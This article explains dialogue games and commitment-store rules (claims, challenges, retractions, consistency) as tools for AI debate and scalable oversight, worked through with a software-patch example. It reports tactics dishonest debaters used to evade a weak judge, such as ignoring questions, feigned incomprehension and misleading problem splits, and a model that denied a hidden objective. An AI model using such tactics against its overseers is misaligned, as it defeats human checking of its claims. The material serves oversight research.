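# Commitment tracking in multi-turn protocols for overseeing AI reasoning

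## What are dialogue games, and why would AI oversight need them?

A dialogue game is a set of rules for an argumentative exchange. The rules fix which moves exist, when a speaker may make each one, what each move does to the speakers' commitments, when the exchange ends and who has won. Medieval logicians studied rules of this kind, and the philosopher Charles Hamblin began their modern study in 1970. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed that two AI systems argue in a similar way to help a human judge answers the human could not check unaided. AI researchers have mostly relied on the judge and the wording of prompts to hold the systems to what they have already said, although logicians had studied such obligations for decades.

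### Answers a judge cannot check

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the limits of ordinary supervision with an AI system that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the contract does what the client wanted, so grading it properly would cost too much. Yet the usual way of tuning a chatbot, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on such grades. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a sound contract from one that merely looks sound, training rewards both. The same problem can arise with human experts. In *Writeup*, their account of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine a physicist who has good reason to be lazy and wrong because their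 pay depends on how good their answers look to a layperson.

Scalable oversight research looks for ways a weaker overseer can judge or train a stronger AI system. One idea is to have a second system, as capable as the first, look for flaws in the first system's work. If a lawyer is checking a contract drafted by an AI and the second system finds a bad clause, the lawyer needs to read only a few lines. But the second system may be mistaken about the clause, or lying, so somebody has to answer it, and the overseer then has to judge an argument.

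### Debate, consultancy and interrogation

In debate, a zero-sum game, two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human who asked had thought of neither point but can judge both. The exchange continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

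In consultancy, one AI argues without an opponent for an answer that may be wrong, and a judge can question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses an "open" version, in which the model defends the answer it produced itself.

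In interrogation, an overseer questions one AI to test its account, without giving it a side to defend. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model cross-examined another about a factual claim to find answers inconsistent with the claim. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbots playing human characters ten set questions on topics such as age and occupation, then forty chained questions that built on the chatbots' replies, and then the first ten again to see whether the answers had changed.

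Debate has the most evidence behind it, but the results are mixed. Michael and colleagues had human experts argue about short stories that the judge had not read, and judges were right 84% of the time under debate and 74% under consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also reports that judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy across several experiments, with human and AI judges, where the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges gained from debate, while weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes did worse.

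### The five parts of a dialogue game

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a review of the logicians' work, follows a dispute about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga grants that it does but still claims that the car is unsafe. When Paul asks why, she cites newspaper reports of airbags that expanded without cause. Paul grants that the newspapers reported this but objects that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga doesn't answer the objection and brings up the car's high top speed. Paul then concedes that he was wrong to call the car safe.

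The first part of a dialogue game is its set of moves. Paul and Olga use the common ones: claiming, asking why, giving a reason, conceding and retracting. A player who concedes accepts the other side's statement for the purposes of the dialogue without having to defend it, so Olga can accept that the car has an airbag and keep arguing.

The second part is the set of rules for which moves may follow which. In most games, a speaker who is asked "why" must either give a reason or retract the claim, rather than change the subject.

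Effect rules form the third part. Each party has a commitment store, a running public record of its commitments, and an effect rule states what a move adds to or removes from it. When Paul cites the airbag, that claim enters his store. When Olga concedes it, it enters hers too. Her question "why?" changes neither store. In Prakken's definition, a store's new contents depend only on the latest move and its previous contents, so anyone who can tell which move each speaker made can keep the record without having an opinion about cars.

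The fourth part is the ending. Formally, a dialogue ends when the rules leave no legal move, which a designer can bring about with a limit on turns or a condition on the commitment stores.

The last part is the outcome, which two families of game decide differently. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, commitments alone determine the winner, so Olga wins because Paul has withdrawn his claim. In conflict resolution, the outcome can differ from what the players are committed to. *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken's later revision of the review, gives the example of a criminal court, which can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. Debate before a judge is also of this second kind. A debater can lose while still committed to its answer, so even a perfect record of commitments would not by itself show who won.

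Prakken also distinguishes the rules of a game from the skill of playing it. The rules of chess determine how a bishop may move, but not whether moving it is wise. Similarly, the rules of a dialogue game determine what Olga may say about airbags, but whether she finds an effective objection depends on her skill.

### Commitment and belief

A commitment is a statement that others can hold a party to because of what the party said, whether or not the party believes it. Prakken again uses the example of the accused, who may publicly defend his innocence while knowing he is guilty. The formal definition assumes no link between a speaker's commitments and beliefs.

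This separation suits AI oversight because researchers can read what a model wrote but cannot yet reliably tell what it believes. Some doubt that "belief" is even the right word. A judge can use the transcript alone to enforce a rule against asserting both a statement and its negation. Enforcing a rule against insincerity would require knowing what the debater believes. Prakken says a protocol has a "public semantics" when the legality of a move never depends on private beliefs.

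A record without contradictions is weak evidence of honesty. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave a model a hidden objective, told it to keep the objective secret and then asked whether it had one. Before they retrained it for candour, the model consistently denied having one. Those denials need not contradict anything else in its commitment store, and a consistency check catches a lie only when it conflicts with another statement.

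Some dialogue games tie commitment more closely to belief. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) adopts Hamblin's public commitment stores but treats each one as a subset of the agent's own knowledge base, so in effect the agents say only what they believe. That assumption is reasonable among cooperating experts, but it rules out the case an overseer worries about, in which an agent says something it doesn't believe.

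### What happened when people debated without such rules

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. Two human experts stood in for capable AI systems, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one, and a judge tried to pick the right answer. The early debates had very little structure, with debaters alternating free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team at first worried about the judges, who were online workers hurrying through the task. They switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably.

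In theory, the honest debater finds the flaw in the other side's argument and keeps the discussion there until the judge sees it. In these debates, the dishonest debater often avoided this. Some ignored questions or requests to stay with one part of the argument. Others claimed that a question was too vague to answer, or pretended not to understand it. In one exchange about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question about the honest debater's answers. Barnes and colleagues interpreted this as an attempt to stall and to control the conversation.

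Judges had trouble remembering which objections a debater had answered and which were still open. Many debates never narrowed to a specific disagreement, and each side instead restated the most compelling part of its case in slightly different words. A less obvious tactic was for the dishonest debater to divide the problem up in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led, within that framework, to the wrong answer.

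This account comes from the people who ran the experiments, and they don't report how often each evasion occurred or succeeded. It does show that the evasions exist and can defeat a careful judge, so we can ask which of them a dialogue game would have stopped.

Ignoring a question is the easiest tactic to handle. If the rules allow only a reason or a retraction in reply to a "why", silence breaks them, and a judge can see that without understanding icebergs. A public record of open challenges would also have saved the judges some of the work of keeping track. Feigned incomprehension is harder to rule out, because honest debaters also need to ask for clarification and may use the same words. Olga steered attention elsewhere when she dropped the newspapers and brought up the top speed. Many dialogue games allow this, since a speaker with a second good argument should be free to use it. A designer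 who wants to stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject has to decide how much to restrict that freedom.

The OpenAI team considered tightening the rules with formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance, and formats that narrow the debate to one claim at a time. Under each of these, a debater committed to a particular sentence could still choose later what it had meant. The team then wrote a much more structured set of rules, with cross-examination to deal with ambiguity.

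Rules for a long exchange are of little use if one objection is enough, and the evidence on whether it is enough is mixed. Elasky and colleagues had strong models propose solutions to programming and logic problems, with a second model as critic and a weaker one as judge. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, and the critic's first statement supplied nearly all the benefit. This may not hold in other settings, because their judge could see the whole problem and the whole proposed answer, and the models had not trained against each other in debate. In the physics debates of 2019, which relied on concepts unfamiliar to the judge, a great deal depended on what happened after the first objection.

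### The link between the two fields

Theorists of AI debate already describe their protocols as games with rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work as designing rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Kovařík and Carey (2019) had already connected AI debate explicitly to the logicians' tradition in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical study of when debate leads to true answers.

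The reasoning behind debate starts from a game that OpenAI staff had played informally. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the original paper, describes two people arguing over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, cannot admit that the eye is there, so he says that the green is a blade of grass. This creates a new problem for him, because grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie forces him to defend another false claim about the photograph, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it to the judge.

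The exchange continues until a debater contradicts their own answer, contradicts a commitment from their earlier arguments, or says something specific enough for the judge to check. Since consistency should usually be easier for the side describing the real world, Kovařík and Carey conclude that commitments and high-level claims "seem critical for the success of debate". They call for a language rich enough to express such claims and for effect rules, in Prakken's sense, that specify how each new argument changes the debaters' commitments. They add that a theory of such debates would need a model of how commitments bear on one another, since storing the sentences does not by itself establish that a blade of grass rules out an eye. Their theorems concern a simpler game in which debaters only reveal true facts.

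Retraction makes dialogue games harder to borrow for AI oversight than they look. Kovařík and Carey call Prakken's language particularly suitable, and they set aside another large body of work on argumentation partly because it deals with reasoning in which speakers can retract claims. But retraction is also one of Prakken's standard moves, and it ends Paul's argument with Olga. Irving and colleagues are stricter, and say that if Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and switches to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the better holiday. They concede that this rule would be unnatural between people who learn from each other as they talk, but defend it for trained debaters who already have the best arguments available.

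Some debate protocols already contain parts of a dialogue game. Elasky and colleagues forbid debaters to switch positions in the middle of a round. Michael and colleagues let the judge write feedback to the debaters, which can place a burden of proof on one of them, so that burden depends on what the judge chooses to write. Kovařík and Carey show that fixed rules can replace only some of this improvisation. Software can ban the repetition of an exact string and stop a debate after a fixed number of rounds, but only a judge can recognise an old point in new words, and stopping when nobody has anything relevant left to say also takes judgement. For commitments, retractions and burdens of proof, designers of oversight protocols likewise have to work out what the rules of a dialogue game can fix and what they must leave to the judge, the incentives and the models themselves.

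## How does a commitment store work, move by move?

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, argue before a judge about a software patch, a small change to an existing program. A claims that the patch is safe, and B asks why. A answers that every caller checks for null values, and that the patch is safe if they all do. A caller is any part of the program that uses the patched code, and a null value is a blank where data should be, which can crash code that doesn't expect it. B asks whether a function, f, is a caller, and A says it is. B then claims that f does not check for null values.

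A is clearly in difficulty, but how much depends on what each side is committed to by this point, which differs between the logicians' systems. Under Hamblin's 1970 rules, B has become committed to the patch being safe because it didn't object when it had the chance.

### Effect rules in three systems

The simplest effect rules, which Prakken found throughout the literature, change only the speaker's store. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it, and asking why changes nothing. Retracting a statement removes it or, if it wasn't there, only declares that the speaker does not hold it. Giving a reason, the move Prakken writes as "since", adds at least the premises, and systems differ over what else it adds. Prakken's own framework also adds the conclusion, because a speaker may give an argument without having first claimed its conclusion. Other systems add the conditional that links the premises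 to the conclusion.

Prakken also lists a question move, which asks for the other side's opinion, but gives no effect rule for it, so presumably it leaves both stores unchanged. The sample set of moves in his own framework omits it. In that framework, every reply must attack or surrender to an earlier move. Cross-examiners often ask questions without revealing their purpose, as B does with the question about f, and Prakken accepts that such questions fit this pattern badly.

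In Hamblin's system H, from *Fallacies* (1970), what one party says can change the other party's store. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, restate the system rule by rule. A statement enters the speaker's store at once, and also enters the hearer's store unless the hearer's next move denies it or declares "no commitment" to it. If the hearer's next move is "why?", the statement enters the hearer's store only when the hearer accepts the reasons given for it, explicitly or tacitly. The reasons, including the conditional that links them to the conclusion, enter both stores under the same rules. Declaring "no commitment" to a statement deletes it from the speaker's own store, unless it is an axiom. Both players hold the axioms from the start.

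Challenges and questions also change commitment stores in H. "Why S?" adds S to the store of the party who has to answer, unless that party denies or disowns S. A question offers one or more alternatives and commits the asker to at least one of them being true. It also commits the hearer to this, unless the hearer rejects all the alternatives together or declares no commitment. Asking "Is it f or g that crashes?" therefore commits the asker to the claim that one of them does. B's question about f commits B to nothing substantive, because its only alternatives are "f is a caller" and "f is not a caller", and one of these must be true.

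A 1971 paper by Hamblin treats such systems more abstractly. It defines a dialectical system as a set of participants, a set of things they can say and a set of legal dialogues, according to Moore and Hobbes (1996) in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*.

*Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (Mackenzie, 1979) went further than Hamblin with a system called DC. *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games* (Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng, 2000) specifies DC move by move. A statement immediately commits both parties, and a hearer who disagrees must act to remove the commitment. If the statement answers a challenge, DC also adds the linking conditional to both stores, even if neither party has stated it. A withdrawal removes a statement from the speaker's store, and a question changes neither store.

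In DC, the challenge "Why S?" adds S to the hearer's store, removes S from the challenger's store, and records "why S?" in the challenger's store as a separate entry. That last entry is there to stop circular arguments, because the challenged party may not answer with a statement that is itself under challenge. If B went on to ask why every caller checks, A could not reply that the patch is safe.

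### The patch dialogue, step by step

In the table, S stands for "the patch is safe", E for "every caller checks for null values" and E→S for "if every caller checks, the patch is safe". F stands for "f is a caller" and K for "f checks". "Waiting" marks a statement that will enter B's store in H unless B objects in time. The table leaves out axioms, and it shows no effect for B's yes-or-no question because the question has none.

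| Move | A's store in all three systems | B's store, Prakken's common rules | B's store, Hamblin's H | B's store, Mackenzie's DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A claims S | S | empty | empty; S waiting | S |
| 2. B asks why S | S | empty | empty; S waiting | why S? |
| 3. A gives E and E→S as reasons | S, E, E→S | empty | empty; S, E, E→S waiting | why S?, E, E→S |
| 4. B asks whether F | S, E, E→S | empty | S, E, E→S | why S?, E, E→S |
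| 5. A answers that F | S, E, E→S, F | empty | S, E, E→S; F waiting | why S?, E, E→S, F |
| 6. B claims not-K | S, E, E→S, F (DC adds not-K; in H it waits for A's reply) | not-K | S, E, E→S, F, not-K | why S?, E, E→S, F, not-K |

A's store is the same in every system until the last move, but B's store differs from the first move, almost entirely because the systems differ in how they treat what B did not say.

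### When silence counts as acceptance

At move 4, B ignores A's reasons and asks about f. This is sensible cross-examination but a blunder under H, because by moving on B tacitly accepts E and E→S. Since those were the reasons B had asked for, S also comes out of suspension and enters B's store. In DC, B's challenge removed S from its store, but B still holds the two statements from which S follows. B found the flaw in the argument, yet under both systems it finishes the exchange with a contradictory store, because it holds that every caller checks, that f is a caller and that f doesn't check.

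*Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes a descendant of DC in which a statement also binds everyone who doesn't object, and explains that this rule reflects the idea that people mostly believe what others tell them. The rule saves cooperative speakers a lot of explicit agreeing, but in an adversarial debate it can be abused. A dishonest debater could make ten claims in one turn, and an honest opponent with room to answer only nine would be bound by the tenth.

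Prakken's common rules avoid this, since nothing enters a party's store unless that party puts it there. A debater can then stay uncommitted by never conceding anything, much as some dishonest debaters in the OpenAI experiments got away with ignoring questions. Prakken's own framework works out the current winner from which moves still stand, and a move that nobody has answered stands. A debater can therefore lose the game by ignoring a good objection, but the objection isn't added to its commitments. That seems fairer, because the record still shows only what each side accepted.

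Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) instead forbids players to stay silent. In the more permissive of its two systems, as Prakken describes it, each player must concede or challenge every premise of the other side's last argument, including unstated premises. Under this rule, B would have had to concede or challenge E in the same turn as it asked about f.

Prakken's dispute about Paul's car shows a drawback of this rule. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, Olga could not concede that the car has an airbag and go straight on to the newspaper reports, because she would also have to respond to the hidden premise in Paul's argument, that a car with an airbag is safe. If she concedes that premise, her commitments imply that the car is safe, and she must concede the whole dispute. If she challenges it, Paul has to argue for something that neither of them wanted to discuss. Forced replies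 still look attractive for oversight if the turns are short enough for a debater to answer everything in them.

Mackenzie's rule on silence also causes a problem when combined with another rule of DC, which forbids a speaker to state anything both parties already hold. B's silence about E puts E into both stores, so A may not repeat the point that B ignored. Wells and Snaith observe in *Reconsidering RepStat Rules in Dialectical Games* that such bans make dialogues between machines more tractable and predictable but don't match how people talk. Bench-Capon and colleagues, who had worked with DC, found its dialogues too stilted for modelling realistic argument.

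### Must a store be consistent?

Some systems require each move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent, and Prakken cites an earlier system of his own as an example. Under this rule, A would have to give up E or F before conceding that f fails to check. Mackenzie's DC instead lets a contradiction remain in a store until the other party notices it and demands that the store's owner resolve it.

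Hamblin considered requiring a player's commitment store to be consistent but decided against it. Woods and Walton report that a player would have to detect "even very remote consequences" of everything in the store to obey the rule, and Hamblin thought this would make some kinds of dialogue nonsensical.

Krabbe (1990) argues in *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies* that a rule of dialogue has to be one that people can apply. A rule can easily ban a statement together with its own denial, and it can ban some slightly less obvious combinations, but the list has to stop somewhere because some contradictions are hard to see. For example, it takes a moment to see that there can be no village barber who shaves exactly those inhabitants who do not shave themselves, because he would shave himself if and only if he didn't. The contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system for the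 foundations of arithmetic was much harder to see, until Bertrand Russell pointed it out.

No mechanical test can decide in all cases whether a set of statements in predicate logic, the logic of "every" and "some", is consistent. A used "every" in its second turn, so its commitments involve predicate logic. Checking three sentences about callers is trivial, but no referee, human or software, could always enforce a protocol rule that demanded consistency without limit.

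Another of Krabbe's objections applies even where checking is easy. One purpose of argument is to expose hidden contradictions, and people cannot do that if the rules prevent anyone from stating them. A contradictory defence can also have some value. In his example, Sue accuses Bill of leaving a greasy spot on her book. Bill replies that he never borrowed it, that the spot was already there, and that he returned the book spotless. These can't all be true, yet Bill might be able to substantiate any one of them, and one would be enough to clear him. A judge would do better to make Bill choose one defence than to reject his case because the three conflict.

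### What a demand to resolve requires

A move called "resolve" makes Bill choose. In Hamblin's H, it deals only with direct contradictions. A player who hears "Resolve S" must declare no commitment to S or no commitment to its denial.

DC has two versions. The first applies when the hearer's store contains statements that are immediately inconsistent, and the hearer must withdraw one of them. The second applies when the hearer has challenged or withdrawn something that follows immediately from statements it still holds. The hearer must then either affirm that consequence or withdraw one of those statements. B has been open to this second demand since move 3, because it challenged S but still holds E and E→S. Once A has answered the question about f, it can require B to accept that the patch is safe or say which reason it rejects. DC therefore gets B to state its doubts eventually, but only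 if A makes the demand.

Mackenzie defined the key word, "immediately", with a list of argument patterns that participants recognise at once as valid. The statement q follows immediately from p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", but r does not, because it takes two steps. Moore and Hobbes explain that Mackenzie meant the list to come from observation. A pattern goes on the list if people would find it bizarre for someone to accept the premises and doubt the conclusion. Kovařík and Carey called for a model of how commitments bear on one another, and this list is a modest version of one.

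The inference "Every caller checks, and f is a caller, so f checks" would surely pass the bizarreness test, but a designer would have to add the pattern because DC's own logic treats "every caller checks" as a single unit. With the pattern on the list, A's store in DC is immediately inconsistent after move 6, and B can demand that A resolve it. A must then drop E, F or not-K, but the rule lets it choose any of them, even if the choice is wrong. A could drop not-K, for example, which it never said and acquired only because B did.

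Players may not challenge the patterns on the list, at least in the version that *Dialethic Dialogue* examines, so two logicians who disagree about a principle of logic cannot argue about it inside the game. This restriction will seldom matter in arguments about software.

### Is A already committed to "f checks"?

After move 5, before B makes its claim, A has said that every caller checks and that f is a caller, but not that f checks (K). If only going on record counts, as Walton and Johnson (2011) put it in their introduction to the *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*, A is not committed to K. None of the three sets of effect rules puts K into A's store. H is especially lenient. Woods and Walton work through a legal dialogue in which a player accepts one statement, accepts that it implies another, and still withdraws the second.

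Yet it would be absurd to let A say "I never claimed that f checks" and carry on as before. Hamblin allowed that a system might count the "very immediate" consequences of a commitment as commitments too. The philosopher Robert Brandom distinguishes acknowledged commitments from consequential ones, which follow from what a person has acknowledged whether or not the person notices. Skovgaard-Olsen's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* applies this distinction to the question of how far reasoners are responsible for everything their beliefs imply.

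A can sensibly be held to K as a consequence, because both premises are on the record in A's own turns and the inference takes one step that nobody would dispute. The record should still mark K as derived, because K depends on E and F, whereas a direct statement would not. If A gave up E, it would no longer have to answer for K, unless it had separately stated that f checks.

Before move 5, the ruling would have been the opposite. The program may have hundreds of callers, and A's saying that they all check did not commit A separately to a claim about each function by name. A became answerable for f only when B's innocent-looking question led it to agree that f was a caller.

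It is tempting to go further and put every logical consequence of A's statements into its store. Logicians call such a store closed under consequence. It would be unworkable, for several reasons:

- It would be infinite as soon as it contained anything. "The patch is safe" implies "the patch is safe or the moon is made of cheese", and so on without end. Hamblin's stores are finite.
- Nobody could reliably say what was in it. E and F imply K exactly when E, F and not-K are inconsistent, so a general test for consequences would also be a general test for consistency, and for the logic of "every" and "some" there isn't one.
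- A single contradiction would fill it with everything. Suppose A conceded not-K without giving up E or F. It would then hold both K and not-K. K implies "f checks or the server is on fire". Add that f doesn't check, and it follows that the server is on fire. The same three steps prove any statement at all, so the record would be useless at the moment when the judge most needed it to locate the mistake.

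A closed record of Frege's system, one that included everything that followed from it, would have contained Russell's contradiction from the day of publication. In a sense Frege was answerable for the contradiction, which is why its discovery mattered so much, but no reader at the time could have written that record down.

The judge has to be able to use the store too, and is by design weaker than the debaters. Counting only immediate consequences therefore suits this arrangement rather well, even though advanced AI systems may well be far less limited than Frege's readers. A debater who sees that r follows from p in two steps can first get its opponent to state the intermediate step q, after which r is one step away. The judge then only has to follow one step at a time. This makes the dialogue longer and gives an evasive opponent more chances to refuse a step.

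### Commitments nobody has stated

K could be derived from the transcript, but Walton and Krabbe also recognise commitments that cannot be. They give each player three stores: one for assertions, which the player may have to defend; one for concessions, which it need not defend; and one for what they call dark-side commitments. Prakken describes these as hidden or veiled commitments that a player brings to the dialogue, often without being aware of them, and that stay fixed throughout.

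Krabbe credits the idea to earlier work by Walton and repeats Walton's example. George, a committed socialist who is fed up with postal strikes, argues that private enterprise should take over the Post Office. His friend Bob objects that socialists don't think private enterprise should run state functions. George hasn't said in this conversation that he holds that view, but he may come to see that he does. If he does, he has to withdraw the proposal or modify his socialism. Krabbe stresses that George may have argued faultlessly throughout.

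A might be in George's position. Suppose that in all its other work A treats untested code as unsafe, and that nobody has tested this patch. B can bring up the principle, and if A admits to it, it goes into A's public store like any other commitment. If A denies it, B can't use either public store to show that A holds it. A judge would need evidence from outside the dialogue, and Prakken notes that a protocol with dark-side commitments no longer has a public semantics. He leaves them out of his own treatment, partly because they are hard to model computationally.

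A rule about hidden commitments appeals to an overseer because what an AI system holds but does not say may matter more than anything in the transcript. But the rule works only as well as the method for finding those commitments. If the overseer already knows which principle should apply, it is easier to put that principle in the "context". In Prakken's definition of a dialogue system, this is a fixed body of knowledge that the players must respect throughout, such as the relevant laws in a legal dispute. The overseer can add the rule about untested code to the context before the argument starts, and B can then use it without having to show that A ever believed it.

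## When may a party take a commitment back?

B has claimed that f does not check for null values. Suppose A reads f, sees that B is right and withdraws its claim that every caller checks. An honest debater would do this to correct a mistake, but a dishonest one would do it too, to save the rest of its case.

If speakers can retract freely, A can escape any refutation B builds from A's own statements by withdrawing one of them as soon as it sees where the argument leads. Hamblin's 1970 rules let both players do this indefinitely. In an example from Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999), a speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy, hears the conclusion that they must therefore accept his statement, and replies that perhaps he isn't trustworthy after all. An accurate commitment store doesn't prevent this, because the speaker isn't denying the earlier statement, only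 withdrawing a premise the other side needs.

Banning retraction is no better. A dispute over one claim ends in agreement only if one side gives up the claim or the other gives up its doubt, so every successful discussion contains at least one retraction. *Commentary on Erik C.W. Krabbe* (Godden) describes a well-known model of ideal discussion in which the whole concluding stage seems to consist of retractions. Under a ban, A would have to keep defending a statement it knows to be false. Irving and colleagues' rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii is such a ban, but it covers only the main answer. A ban is much harder to defend for the hundreds of smaller statements in a long argument about code, where even an honest debater will get some wrong.

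### Permissive and rigorous dialogues

Walton and Krabbe solve this by using different rules in different parts of the same conversation. Most of it is a permissive dialogue, in which the parties explore each other's actual positions and may withdraw most commitments, though doing so has consequences. Within it, they can start a rigorous dialogue, a short exchange on one narrow point in which nobody may retract anything until the point is settled.

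The consequences of retracting a commitment in the permissive part of the dialogue depend on which of Krabbe's four kinds it is. A free concession is one the speaker made simply because the other side asked. A presumption stands until somebody gives a reason against it. An axiom is a commitment both sides agree on for the whole dialogue. A principle is a dark-side commitment that a party has admitted to, as George might admit to his socialism.

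| Commitment | Can the speaker withdraw it? | Must the speaker justify withdrawing it? | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | Yes | No | The speaker loses the dispute about that claim |
| Reason | Yes | No | Reasons that worked jointly with it go too, as do reasons given in its support |
| Free concession | Yes | No | If the speaker had also asserted the statement, the assertion goes too |
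| Presumption | Yes | Yes | As for a free concession |
| Axiom or principle | No | Does not arise | A speaker who gives it up leaves the dialogue |

A speaker doesn't have to justify withdrawing a claim or a reason, because it would be odd to demand an argument for giving in.

The rule about reasons is meant to keep the discussion relevant. In Krabbe's example, Peter says the good skating weather will hold, because John says the almanac says so. When his friend doubts the almanac, Peter drops it and points to the weather reports instead. The friend then asks whether John can be trusted. This no longer matters, since John's word was only evidence of what the almanac said. Peter's retraction should therefore remove the whole argument, including the part about John. Krabbe later accepted a correction from Chris Reed, who had commented on the paper, that only reasons that depend on each other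 should be withdrawn together. If A had also argued separately that the patch passed its tests, that argument would still stand after A retracted "every caller checks".

The listener's retractions also have consequences. A listener that has conceded every premise of an argument must concede the conclusion or take back a premise. If another argument supported that premise, the listener must also reject part of that argument, and so on. It may eventually reach a presumption, which it can't drop without a reason, or a statement it needs for its own case.

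These rules still let a party undermine an argument by withdrawing a free concession. A said that f is a caller only because B asked, so A can take it back without explanation, and B loses the counterexample that depends on it. A designer could prevent this by treating the program's list of callers as an axiom. If the list might be incomplete, the designer could treat it as a presumption instead, and A would have to explain why f doesn't belong on it.

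### A short exchange without retractions

Just after saying that f is a caller, A might instead refuse to accept that f checks for null values. If B thinks A's position plainly implies that it does, and the two are stuck, Walton and Krabbe's rules let B demand a rigorous dialogue on this one point.

B picks f as an instance of "every caller". A must grant that if f is a caller, then f checks, and A has already granted that f is a caller. A has no defence left, so B wins the exchange and A must concede that f checks. If B had lost, the permissive dialogue would have resumed where it stopped.

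When the permissive dialogue resumes, A may retract this new concession only if it also retracts at least one of the earlier statements that B used to win. If A could retract the concession alone, B's win would achieve nothing. A can say it was wrong that every caller checks, or that f is a caller, but it cannot keep both statements and deny what follows from them.

This arrangement suits a weak judge rather well because the premises stay fixed for a short stretch of argument, and an honest debater can correct a premise afterwards. But a rigorous dialogue settles only what follows from A's statements. Prakken describes it as a discussion of the logical implications of the players' commitments, so B can win the exchange about f even though f doesn't check for anything.

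### What falls with "every caller checks"

After B's objection, A's store under Prakken's common rules contains S (the patch is safe), E (every caller checks), E→S (if every caller checks, the patch is safe) and F (f is a caller). A then withdraws E. The retraction rule determines which other commitments, if any, are removed with it.

| Rule | Leaves the store | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the statement A named | E | S, E→S, F |
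| Walton and Krabbe's rule for reasons | E, E→S | S, F |
| Remove whatever rested on E | E, S | E→S, F |

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used the first rule in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They built PERSUASIO, a platform where people and language models debate under a version of Prakken's rules. When a speaker retracts something, a language model identifies the statements withdrawn and the system removes only those. In the patch example, "the patch is safe" would stay in A's store even though A's only reason for it is gone. The patch may still be safe for some other reason, but a judge can't tell from the store that B's objection weakened A's case.

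Walton and Krabbe's rule removes more. When a party retracts a reason, the rule also removes whatever supported that reason or worked with it. It leaves the conclusion in place, so Peter keeps his claim about the skating weather and A keeps its claim about the patch. A now needs a new argument for its claim. For example, it might argue that the patched code never returns a null value, so it doesn't matter whether the callers check.

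The third rule comes from truth maintenance, a technique that AI researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s. A truth maintenance system records the justification for each conclusion and drops the conclusion when that justification no longer holds. *PACMI* (2026) adapts this idea to the long-term memory of AI agents. *DeepRewind* (2026) similarly rolls back the claims, plans and pieces of draft that a research agent based on a failed assumption. Dropping dependent conclusions makes sense for an agent working alone, since a plan built on a false assumption can do harm.

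In a debate, the same rule can be harsh. A's opening claim was "The patch is safe", and in pure persuasion a party loses as soon as its opening claim leaves its commitment store. A would therefore lose the whole debate by honestly correcting one reason, even if it had a better one ready.

S may not have rested on E. A claimed S first and gave E only when B asked why, so a record could show S either as a claim in its own right or as the conclusion of an argument. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which describes a program for checking conversations with language models, proves that its method removes the withdrawn premise and everything recorded as depending on it, and nothing else. The proof takes the recorded links as given, so someone still has to decide whether to record a link from E to S.

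### The smallest possible change

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known theory of how to give up a belief. *PACMI* summarises its guiding principle as minimal change, which means giving up no more than necessary. The theory deals with sets of beliefs closed under consequence, but the principle also works for a finite store. To withdraw E, A should keep the largest part of the store that doesn't imply E. Here that part is S, E→S and F, so A should remove only E.

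Minimal change thus agrees with the first rule in the table. It keeps S because it depends on what A's statements imply, not on why A made them. S and E→S do not together imply E, so A can hold both without being committed to E again.

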